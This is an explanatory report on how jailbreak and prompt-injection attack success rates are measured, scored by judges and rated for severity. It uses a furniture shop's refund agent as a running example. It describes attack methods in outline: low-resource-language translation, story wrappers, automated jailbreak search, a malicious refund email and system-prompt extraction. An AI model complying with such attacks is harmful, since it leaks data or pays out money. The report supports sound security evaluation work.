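A tester could also count a jailbreak only if it works every time. If a prompt works on half of all attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. An attacker usually needs only one success, so counting any success is closer to the real risk, while the strict rule is better for finding prompts that the shop's programmers can reproduce. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) applied a strict rule to the judge's verdicts, counting a jailbreak only if the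 judge called it harmful ten times out of ten. This cut the ASR of the attacks tested by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict.

An attack success rate (ASR) is almost meaningless without the number of attempts, but even developers don't always report that number. In a comparison of safety documents from May 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark. OpenAI published a single score, and Google published no prompt injection rate.

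### "Harmful" prompts that break no policy

An ASR can also mislead when the test prompts often succeed without an attack. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 prompts meant to ask for things that the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google forbid. Without any jailbreak, these prompts "succeeded" between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the time in some categories, such as adult content.

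Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were innocent. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. In the political activities category, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts. Seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Yet the study had concluded that jailbreaks worked best in this category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

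The furniture shop can check for this problem without statistics by asking to see the prompts. If the assessment counted it as a failure when the agent explained how to remove a lock from a second-hand filing cabinet, the shop may want the agent to keep answering such questions.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

The best-known commercial ASR dates from January 2025, shortly after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Robust Intelligence, a start-up Cisco had bought, tested R1 with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The team drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. It then ran an automated jailbreaking program against the model, and people checked the results. The program found a jailbreak for all 50 prompts, an ASR of 100%. The assessment cost less than $50.

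OpenAI's o1 had an ASR of 26% in the same test, and four other models ranged from 36% to 96%, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety, and recommended that companies use third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells.

Sampling error is a minor problem here, even with only 50 prompts. For 50 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 93% to 100% by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples. (If the true rate were 93%, 50 straight successes would occur less than 3% of the time.) For o1's 13 successes in 50 attempts, the interval is about 16% to 40%. These ranges are too far apart for sampling error to explain the difference. DeepSeek's own tests also found R1 less safe than o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when testers combined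 harmful questions with jailbreaking templates, 85.9% of R1's replies were unsafe, compared with 12.1% of o1's.

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same team, lists an attack success rate of 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or 48 out of 50. The interval is about 87% to 99%, which overlaps with R1's, so the gap between 96% and R1's 100% could be due to chance. A reader commenting under Cisco's post had pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better".

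The intervals account only for the random choice of these 50 prompts from HarmBench, not for the number of attempts per prompt, which Cisco's post doesn't give. Sabbaghi and colleagues' paper, dated 4 February 2025, also reports a 100% ASR for DeepSeek and allows up to 240 queries per goal by default. If Cisco used the same settings, a model that complied on only 2% of independent attempts would still have about a two-in-three chance of failing on all 50 prompts. R1 was almost certainly weaker than that, since DeepSeek found that 25.2% of R1's replies were unsafe even without a jailbreak. But a 100% ASR doesn't show how often a model complies.

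The same paper shows how much the number of attempts could matter. The ASR against GPT-4o was 34% when the team sent only the most promising prompt for each goal, and 94% when it sent all the prompts from the same search. The paper also gives 56% for o1-preview. That is well outside the interval around the 26% that SecurityWeek reported for o1, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. It may come from the attack settings or from the version of the model, since Cisco's post uses both names for the OpenAI model.

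The intervals don't show whether the prompts matter to a particular buyer, either. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text and harassing messages as well as for help with chemical weapons. A furniture shop considering R1 for its agent would learn that a customer could probably make the agent write something embarrassing. Cisco also tested the model without the system prompt and guardrail that a shop would normally add.

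The suggestion about causes has the least support. Cisco compared finished models from different companies, which differ in many ways besides training cost. A better comparison is between R1 and V3, the earlier DeepSeek model it was built on. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, V3 gave unsafe replies 36.4% of the time and R1 85.9%, which fits Cisco's suggestion. But *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports the opposite for 35 other attack probes, with an average ASR of 34.94% for R1 and 39.14% for its non-reasoning counterpart. The training may have made R1 weaker against some attacks and stronger against others, or DeepSeek may have put little effort into safety, as another commenter proposed.

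Cisco's more recent work is more careful. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapts to each reply. They warn that single-prompt rates alone may be a poor basis for security decisions. Gemini 3 Pro's ASR rose from 18.1% on single prompts to 73.4% in conversations, while Amazon's Nova Lite's fell by almost 35 points. In one version of Grok, the conversational ASR was 44.83 points lower with reasoning turned on, so reasoning doesn't always make a model easier to jailbreak. They state that their figures describe models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product.

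### Two other measures

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), from the industry association MLCommons, which develops benchmarks, proposes a measure that accounts for how a model behaves without an attack. The "resilience gap" is the share of safe replies to plain harmful requests minus the share when the same requests come with a jailbreak, with both scored the same way. In DeepSeek's figures, R1's safe share fell from 74.8% to 14.1%, a gap of 60.7 points, while o1's gap was 3.1 points.

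Measuring how far a jailbreak lowers a model's share of safe responses addresses one of Chouldechova and colleagues' complaints, because innocent prompts that every model answers count against the model both with and without the jailbreak and mostly cancel out. But this measure can make an unsafe model look good. A model whose safe share falls from 30% to 25% has a smaller drop than one that goes from 99% to 90%, even though it is far less safe both before and after the jailbreak. MLCommons therefore also reports a model's ordinary safety grade. The drop isolates the effect of the jailbreak only if the plain requests get as many tries as the attacks.

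The October 2025 release was a draft with a narrow scope. It used publicly known attacks and built on a benchmark of single exchanges in English. Its prompts came from a practice set that developers can use, which makes it easier to train a model to pass. MLCommons tested only open-weight models and didn't name them in the results, so buyers couldn't look up the model they planned to rent.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures security by estimating what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak" (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). This is an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber attacks or biology. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would cost $58 if it had to work in every field tested, or $24 for cyber attacks alone. The estimate for Gemini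 3.1 Pro was also below $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The price of breaking a model is a useful measure because it includes retries. If one model breaks on the tenth attempt and another on the ten-thousandth, both may have an ASR of 100%, but the second will be far more expensive to break. Cisco's bill of less than $50 was arguably more informative than its headline ASR, since it works out to under a dollar per prompt.

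The price still depends on who is attacking. FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert's choice of techniques increased the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the test used about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks and was deliberately easier than it could have been, because the attacks didn't adapt to the model's refusals. Because a jailbreak counts only if it works on at least three quarters of requests, a model with dozens of jailbreaks that each work on half would count as unbroken, even though an attacker could get most answers by using several of them.

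### Tracking one system over time

Most problems with ASRs come from comparing figures that different people obtained in different ways. A company that repeats the same test on its own product avoids much of this, because the goals, number of attempts and scoring stay the same. Developers use ASRs this way. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate of prompt injection after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. These figures are good evidence of improvement against that set of attacks, but they don't measure a customer's actual risk.

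The furniture shop could rerun its 1,000 prompts whenever its supplier updates the model. It would have to allow for chance, since a prompt that works today may fail tomorrow even if the product hasn't changed. A fall from 30 successes to 20 could easily be chance, but a fall from 30 to 10 probably isn't. The shop should also have someone read a sample of the replies each time, because a new model may write in a different style. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge can be accurate on one model's replies and unreliable on another's.

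A fixed set of test prompts becomes less informative once the product's programmers have seen it. They can add the 30 successful prompts to a blocklist and bring the success rate to zero without making the agent harder to fool with other prompts. MLCommons keeps a hidden set of prompts for its official safety benchmark for this reason. The shop's assessors could do the same by showing the programmers only half the prompts. If the success rate then falls on that half but stays at 3% on the other, the programmers have blocked the prompts they saw without fixing the weakness.

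## Scoring: who decides that an attack succeeded

The furniture shop's assessors reported 30 successes in 1,000 prompts after a judge had sorted the replies into successes and failures. A judge can be a person, a rule or a model, and its mistakes are counted in the attack success rate (ASR).

Some scoring mistakes are crude. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model replied with a warning to keep detergent away from children. A common scoring rule counts that reply as a successful jailbreak because it doesn't begin with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry".

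### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, and as a success if it doesn't. The rule costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same reply. But it can mistake a harmful answer for a refusal, because the lists include common words. One widely copied list has 37 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "unethical", "never" and "is not". Under that list, a complete guide to phishing would count as a refusal if it advised the reader never to reuse a sender's address.

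A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples specifically to score replies. Two appear often in the research. The HarmBench classifier takes the harmful request and the reply, and labels whether the reply is an instance of the forbidden behaviour. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels the text as safe or unsafe.

The third kind is a general chat model with written grading instructions, which may be a single yes-or-no question or a detailed rubric. StrongREJECT, a published rubric, has the judge note whether the reply refuses and rate how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0 and any other reply scores (s + c − 2) / 8, so a reply rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625. The tester then picks a cutoff, often 0.5, above which a reply counts as a success.

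People are the standard for checking the other three, but they are slow and they disagree. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled the same replies and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People can also miss errors in subjects they don't know. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, note that an annotator who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

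Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming. To score the replies, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used prompted models, 14 used keyword rules and 13 used people. Some used more than one method. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

### What counts as a success

Two judges can disagree about whether an attack succeeded without either being wrong, because one may check whether the model did what the prompt asked and the other whether the reply could hurt anyone. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, one model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. Another model, asked for fake news, produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody.

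Wan and colleagues used a rule that depends on severity to decide whether an attack succeeded. For weapons or hacking, a reply that offers steps counts as a success even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the text has to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes don't count. Another team could reasonably use a different rule and get a different success rate from the same replies.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the score at which an attack counts as successful. One of Wan and colleagues' judges rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only the top score, as some published work does, gave 1.3%.

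### How a judge's errors change the rate

If each goal gets one attempt, the ASR that a fallible judge will report, on average, is

Expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the true attack success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful.

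Suppose that 20 of the shop's 1,000 replies were really harmful, so a is 2%, and that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. It will flag 18 of the 20 harmful replies and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported ASR will be 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate, and the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes, will be only about 16%. The judge is right about 900 of the 1,000 replies, so a seller could truthfully call it 90% accurate, but a judge that labeled every reply harmless would be 98% accurate.

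The formula can also be turned round to estimate the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The shop's assessors reported that 3% of attacks succeeded, or 30 out of 1,000. If their judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the true rate is about 2.2%. If it wrongly flags 3%, the true rate could be zero, with all 30 reported successes being false alarms. A shop can't tell these cases apart unless it knows the judge's false-positive rate to within a percentage point or two.

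A judge's errors can also make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that attackers can break half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. In a similar case with a real model, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

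Repeated attempts make false alarms worse, since each one gives the judge another chance to err. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures would, over 50 attempts per goal, report about 39.5% of goals as achieved even if none were. (This assumes that the errors are independent.)

### One set of attacks, several judges

The largest gap between scoring methods comes from Nguyen and colleagues' own experiment. One of their attacks translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back into English. The team tried 50 requests on each of three models, for a total of 150 cases. A keyword rule counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 following the StrongREJECT rubric counted 4 (2.7%).

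The team read the 50 final replies from one of the models, Vicuna, to see why. In 31 of them, the model had translated the request back into English without refusing or helping. Nobody had validated the Qwen3 judge, so 2.7% may not be the true rate, but 96.0% is clearly far too high.

Even without the keyword rule, the judges could not be ranked consistently from lenient to strict. A trained classifier counted 94 successes out of 150 for the translation attack, far more than Qwen3 did. For an attack that wraps requests in a science-fiction story, the classifier counted none and Qwen3 counted 56. A buyer therefore can't correct for the choice of judge by subtracting a fixed amount.

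*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used a better standard of comparison, a set of 596 replies that three people had each labelled. By majority vote, about 45% of the replies were harmful. Gao ran the HarmBench classifier and three small chat models on all 596. The last two columns below are derived from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report | ASR × precision |
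|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

The reported attack success rate could be anything from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The classifier counted too many successes, while the chat models missed between a third and nearly all of the real ones. Gao also found that harmless framing around harmful text, such as an opening apology, often reversed the chat models' correct verdicts.

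The comparison favours the classifier, because its developers assembled these 596 replies to validate it. The chat models were also small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a large current model with a good rubric might do much better.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, compared small and large judges. Each judge sorted the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. On one set of replies, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179. Llama still agreed with Bin Safi's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the replies, because most were refusals that both labelled correctly.

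The small judges mostly mislabeled compliance as evasion, apparently because of the style of the replies. The instructions described evasion as retreating into fiction, disclaimers or educational overviews without giving harmful detail, but several of the attacks asked for harmful answers in those same styles. The larger judges may also have missed some compliance. In a small sample from that set, human labels implied a compliance rate of about 28%, compared with about 15% from Gemini's labels on the same replies.

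Davis and colleagues found that the choice of judge can decide the result, even among models of similar size. They gave the same yes-or-no question to three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For one attack, the ASR was 6% with Qwen as the judge and 88% with Gemma. They ran the attack separately for each judge, so some of the gap may come from differences in the replies.

Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between models even when the replies are identical. Wan and colleagues had eight judges score 1,040 replies from two Llama models under the same attack. Human labels gave the models nearly equal attack success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3), while OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2). The classifier missed many of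 Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews, and the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. One person did all the human labelling, but refusals to discuss bombs are easy to recognize without a second labeller.

### Is judging a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes the strongest claim against automated judges, that they do only slightly better than chance on replies to jailbreaks. The team ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected 6,642 human labels. It compared those labels with the verdicts of four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. For its main comparison, the team balanced the sample so that half of the replies were harmful and guessing would score 50%. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests. Average accuracy across all four judges was 53% or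 57% (the paper gives both figures), and moving the cutoff for counting a reply as harmful didn't help much.

People labelled only the replies that another judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Labelling every reply would have been expensive, since one of the attacks tried each request up to 10,000 times and most attempts failed. But this left out all the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, so the sample is much harder to judge than the full output of a test.

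The paper also contains a misprint that affects how inaccurate the StrongREJECT judge appears. It describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts give the reverse percentages. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer labels at each higher level of harm. If so, nearly four out of five replies that the judge had flagged were harmless. This figure doesn't measure the judge's precision in general, because the sample had an unusual mix of attacks.

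The same judges did far better on other samples. The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with human labels on 92 of 97 replies (94.8%), and its five errors were all false alarms.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of labelled replies, 730 in total. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It was 92.3% accurate on one set and 95.2% on the other, which contained no outright refusals. The second result suggests that a judge can do well even without easy refusals in the sample. JADES's developers built the first set, which might have given it an advantage there, but it also came first on the second.

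Accuracy still makes the weaker methods look better than they are. In the set without refusals, 257 of the 330 attacks had failed, so a judge that marked every attack as failed would be 78% accurate. A method that uses a single overall verdict was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the attacks it counted as successes had failed.

Independent evidence also supports the idea that jailbreaks make judging harder. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety questions, compared judges' errors on original and transformed questions across several categories of harm. Disagreement with the reference labels was higher on the transformed questions in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and category. A judge's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on jailbreaks, though "coin flip" is too strong a description of automated judging in general. An ASR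 counts the replies that look harmful, so a judge that is good only at recognising refusals isn't much use to a buyer.

### Why studies disagree about the direction of error

Some of these studies conclude that published attack success rates are too high and others that they are too low, partly because people labelled different kinds of replies in each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has no human labels for replies that the StrongREJECT judge scored as failed attacks, so it could show the judge's false alarms but not the successful attacks it missed.

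Whether a judge over-reports also depends on the true success rate, a. It over-reports when its false alarms outnumber its misses, which happens when FPR × (1 − a) is larger than (1 − TPR) × a. The judge in the shop example, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, over-reports if the true rate is below 50% and under-reports if it is above.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* shows how this can mislead. Its judge missed 26 harmful replies in a sample of 270 and wrongly flagged about 10, so the paper calls its success rates lower bounds. But its figures imply that roughly 195 of the 270 replies were harmful, which means the judge caught about 87% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. If the shop used the same judge on a set of replies, 2% of which were harmful, it would get an ASR of about 15%.

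The style of the replies can also change a judge's error rates. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword rule wrongly flagged 53.2% of failed attacks as successful, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, a keyword rule wrongly flagged only 27 of 992 (2.7%). Most attacks in that experiment produced plain refusals, which a list of refusal phrases is good at catching. The rule fails when an attack makes the model ramble, translate or change the subject.

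Many attack tools add another bias because they use a judge to choose which prompt to try next or which reply to keep. This process favors replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful, as well as replies that are harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that selects the worst of many replies had the highest attack success rate before the team corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Assessors who use automated attack tools should use a different judge for the final score.

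### Which remedies work

People could judge the replies in a test as small as the shop's, or in Cisco's test of DeepSeek. One person who spends half a minute on each reply can read 1,000 in a little over eight hours. Automated judges become necessary when a test produces tens of thousands of replies or when a company wants to rerun it after every update.

If a judge is necessary, the most useful check is to have people label a sample of its verdicts from the same test. The shop's assessors should read all 30 flagged replies. If only 18 are real successes, the judge's precision is 60% and the corrected ASR is 1.8%. Multiplying the ASR by precision removes the false alarms. In Gao's data, this would lower the HarmBench classifier's ASR from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%.

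Correcting for a judge's precision doesn't account for the harmful replies it missed. Qwen2.5-7B had the best precision in Gao's test, and correcting for it leaves the ASR at 8%. To find misses, someone has to read replies that the judge passed. The shop's assessors could label a random 200 of the 970 unflagged replies, but even if all 200 were harmless, the 970 could plausibly include about 14 harmful ones. That is a large number compared with the 18 already found, so at these low rates a small sample of passed replies gives only weak reassurance.

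When each goal gets many attempts, a tester can also require more than one flagged reply before trusting a success. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) counts a goal as 1 − (1 − p)^K of a success when a judge with precision p has flagged K replies for it. The corrected ASR is the average over all goals. With a precision of 50%, a goal with one flagged reply counts as half a success, and a goal with five counts as 0.97. With the 16% precision from the shop example, a goal would need 18 flagged replies to reach 0.95.

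The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. They often won't be, since a judge that wrongly scores one back-translated request as compliance will probably do the same with the next four. Someone should read several of the flagged replies before treating them as separate evidence.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably correct scoring errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong, and averaging their scores didn't produce a clear match with human ratings. When all the other judges had misjudged a reply, the remaining one usually did too. But disagreement between judges is an easy way to choose which replies people should read. Wan and colleagues' eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, passing 918 and flagging 10. One judge missed only three of the 48 real successes, so at most three could be among the 918 replies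 that every judge passed. A person who read only the other 122 replies would have found at least 45 successes.

Better instructions help some judge models more than others. In Mu's comparison, the StrongREJECT rubric was 89.5% accurate on one set and 93.0% on the other, with a 27-billion-parameter model as the judge. Davis and colleagues used the same rubric with their three smaller models, and it caught only 13% to 23% of the successes in the 596 replies that Gao also used. The two studies used different cutoffs and replies, so model size may not explain the whole gap. A seller that cites the rubric's accuracy should still test the rubric with its own judge model.

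Davis and colleagues propose a different procedure. One model sees only the reply and reconstructs the request that the reply would answer. A model then writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something slightly different. In each of five comparisons, a model sees the original request, the reconstruction and one decoy, and decides whether the reconstruction, the decoy or neither asks for the same thing as the original. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. For the detergent warning, the reconstruction would be something like "explain why detergent is dangerous to children", which doesn't match the original request.

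This procedure was much better at avoiding false alarms from refusals, and it reduced the spread between judges. The attack that had scored between 6% and 88% now scored between 36% and 48%. But on the 596 labelled replies, the procedure missed between 29% and 61% of the successes, depending on the model, because many harmful replies didn't contain enough detail to reconstruct the request. Davis and colleagues warn against using it alone to certify that a model is safe.

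Bin Safi's remedy is to report the count for each class when a judge sorts replies into several, which takes almost no extra work. If the counts show 330 evasions and no cases of compliance, someone should probably read the evasions.

Scoring is easier when the test concerns actions. In *SynChain* (2026), a model judged attacks on computer-using agents from their logs and the files they produced. It agreed with people on 96 of 100 cases, and the other four were false alarms. For the shop's refund agent, the tester may not need a model, because the payment records will show whether the tool server paid.

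### What to ask a commercial assessor

These are all academic tests, mostly of small open-weight models, and none examined a judge that a commercial assessor uses on clients' products. A consultancy that uses a large current model, writes a rubric for the client and has a person check every flagged reply could do much better than most of the judges tested, while a start-up that runs a small local model to save money could do as badly as the worst of them.

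An industry benchmark gives some idea of what a seller could disclose. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) includes the judge's scoring rubric and measured error rates. MLCommons shows the judge's prompts, component models and cutoffs only to authorised reviewers, because developers could otherwise tune their models to the judge. It acknowledges that the error rate is still above its target, which is one reason it doesn't publish each system's results by type of harm.

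An assessor could make the same argument for keeping its judge's prompt secret, but not for withholding the judge's precision and recall, which are of little use to anyone trying to game the test. The shop should ask for both figures, how many labelled replies they are based on, and whether those replies came from a product like its own. It should also ask for the 1,000 replies themselves. Its staff can read them in a day or so, and they know better than the assessor what the shop's agent must never say.

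## Findings: when a bad output is a security flaw, and when it is fixed

Suppose the furniture shop's staff read the 30 flagged replies and agree that 18 contain forbidden text. Most of those 18 may not be security findings, though the assessors might list them all that way, because a model can write something it shouldn't without giving an attacker anything useful.

### The parts of a finding

A security finding has four parts, shown here for a malicious email to the shop's refund agent:

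- an attacker with stated access (anyone who can email the shop)
- a boundary that the attacker crosses (customers may not approve their own refunds)
- a consequence (the shop pays up to $200 for goods that arrived intact)
- a record that lets somebody else repeat the attack

A finding that lacks only a record of the test is a demonstration. RockCyber describes the typical demonstration as a screenshot of a single prompt that worked once, on one build, under conditions nobody wrote down. The shop should still investigate a screenshot that shows another customer's address, but its programmers can't tell from the picture what to change, or check later whether the change worked.

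A quality defect makes the product worse without letting anyone cross a security boundary. If the agent gives the wrong width for a sofa, for example, the customer is unhappy, but no attacker is involved. RockCyber distinguishes quality defects from security flaws by asking whether the system is still fit for its purpose. By that test, rude language may be only a quality issue, while an agent that leaks another user's data is unfit for use. The answer depends on the product, since rude language might well make a children's tutor unfit. A quality defect can also cost the shop more than a minor security flaw, so the shop shouldn't use these labels to decide what to fix first.

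### Leaked system prompts and invented passwords

An assessor who gets the agent to repeat its system prompt can report this under *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in OWASP's top ten. But that entry says that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that operators shouldn't use it as a security control. Attackers can work out most of the instructions anyway by talking to the system and watching how it responds. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not count revealing them as a cybersecurity risk.

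If the shop's prompt covers only tone and opening hours, the only defensible severity rating for leaking it is "none", but the rating could be "critical" if the prompt contains a working password for the order database. In that case the flaw is that the password is in the prompt, and the fix is to change the password and store it elsewhere. Teaching the model not to reveal it would still leave the password exposed to an attacker who finds a way around that.

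OWASP gives a less obvious example, a bank whose chatbot prompt mentions a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Knowing the limit is of little use to an attacker if the bank's software enforces it. If the limit is enforced only by the prompt, that weak enforcement is the flaw, even if the prompt never leaks. A report inflates a leaked-prompt finding when it treats the issue's place in OWASP's top ten as a severity rating. The category name has become even less informative since OWASP broadened the category in 2026.

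Invented secrets are easier to assess. Language models write plausible text, so an agent asked for the administrator's password may make one up even if it has never had access to a real one. OWASP recommends pairing attacks with an automatic check where possible, such as a search pattern for sensitive data. But a pattern that matches anything shaped like a password or card number will also match an invented one.

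The assessor can avoid this by planting a fake customer record with a unique phone number and checking whether the agent reveals that number. The shop can also compare a suspicious reply with its real records. If nothing matches, there was no leak, and a report that lists the string as "credential disclosure: critical" is wrong. Asking the same question several times also helps a little, because an invented password may change between runs, though a model can also repeat it.

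### Harmful text that is freely available

Suppose one of the 18 replies explains how to pick a simple lock. The customer has got past the model's training but learned nothing they couldn't find in a library book. A low severity rating is defensible because the reply might embarrass the shop. A report could inflate the rating by basing it on how alarming the text sounds.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity that treats availability more formally. It measures "capability gain", or how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

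Disagreements about severity can have large consequences. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. The US Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could reproduce the demonstrations. If so, the jailbreak added little capability. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which is a good reason for someone else to make the comparison.

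### A real refund, and an attack that works once in twenty tries

An email that triggers an undeserved refund is a complete finding if the assessors kept a record. High severity is defensible if an attacker can repeat the trick across many orders. Medium may be fairer if the money can only go back to the card used for a genuine order and the shop limits total refunds per day. The assessors would inflate the finding by claiming "complete compromise of the agent", or by assuming, without testing, that larger refunds would work. If they used a copy of the product that couldn't make payments, they have shown only that the agent requested a refund, and should say so.

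If the email works only once in twenty tries, an attacker who can send 100 of them still has about a 99% chance of at least one refund. At $200 per success, each email earns $10 on average and costs almost nothing to send. The severity is therefore not much lower than for an attack that always works. It would be lower if each failure alerted the shop's staff, or if the attacker had only one chance.

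OWASP asks assessors to report how often a finding reproduces instead of a single pass or fail, and not to dismiss rare outcomes that would do great damage. The rate may be uncertain, since one success in 20 tries is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 24%, by the Wilson method used earlier for Cisco's test.

A report can make an unreliable attack look reliable by showing only the run that worked. The shop's programmers can make the opposite mistake if they try the email three times, see it fail each time, and mark the finding "cannot reproduce". An attack that works 5% of the time will fail all three tries about 86% of the time.

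### How assessors score severity

Most security teams score severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The assessor answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much it damages data or service. A public formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical (*Narratives Mislead*, 2026).

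Two assessors may answer the questions differently, but readers can see where they disagree. They can't do this with a proprietary score that the seller doesn't explain. If the shop's agent gets "AI risk: 87 out of 100", the shop can't tell whether the number reflects the refund email or the lock-picking instructions. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's guide for buyers warns against scores given without an explanation of how the seller calculated severity or how to reproduce the results. Under the guide, a person should also verify high-severity findings.

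Some evidence supports keeping a person involved. *Narratives Mislead* tested how well language models assign CVSS scores to reports from bug bounty schemes, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. Its benchmark contains 240 reports with scores validated by the software's vendors. The models tended to err in particular directions, so averaging several models' ratings would not necessarily correct the errors.

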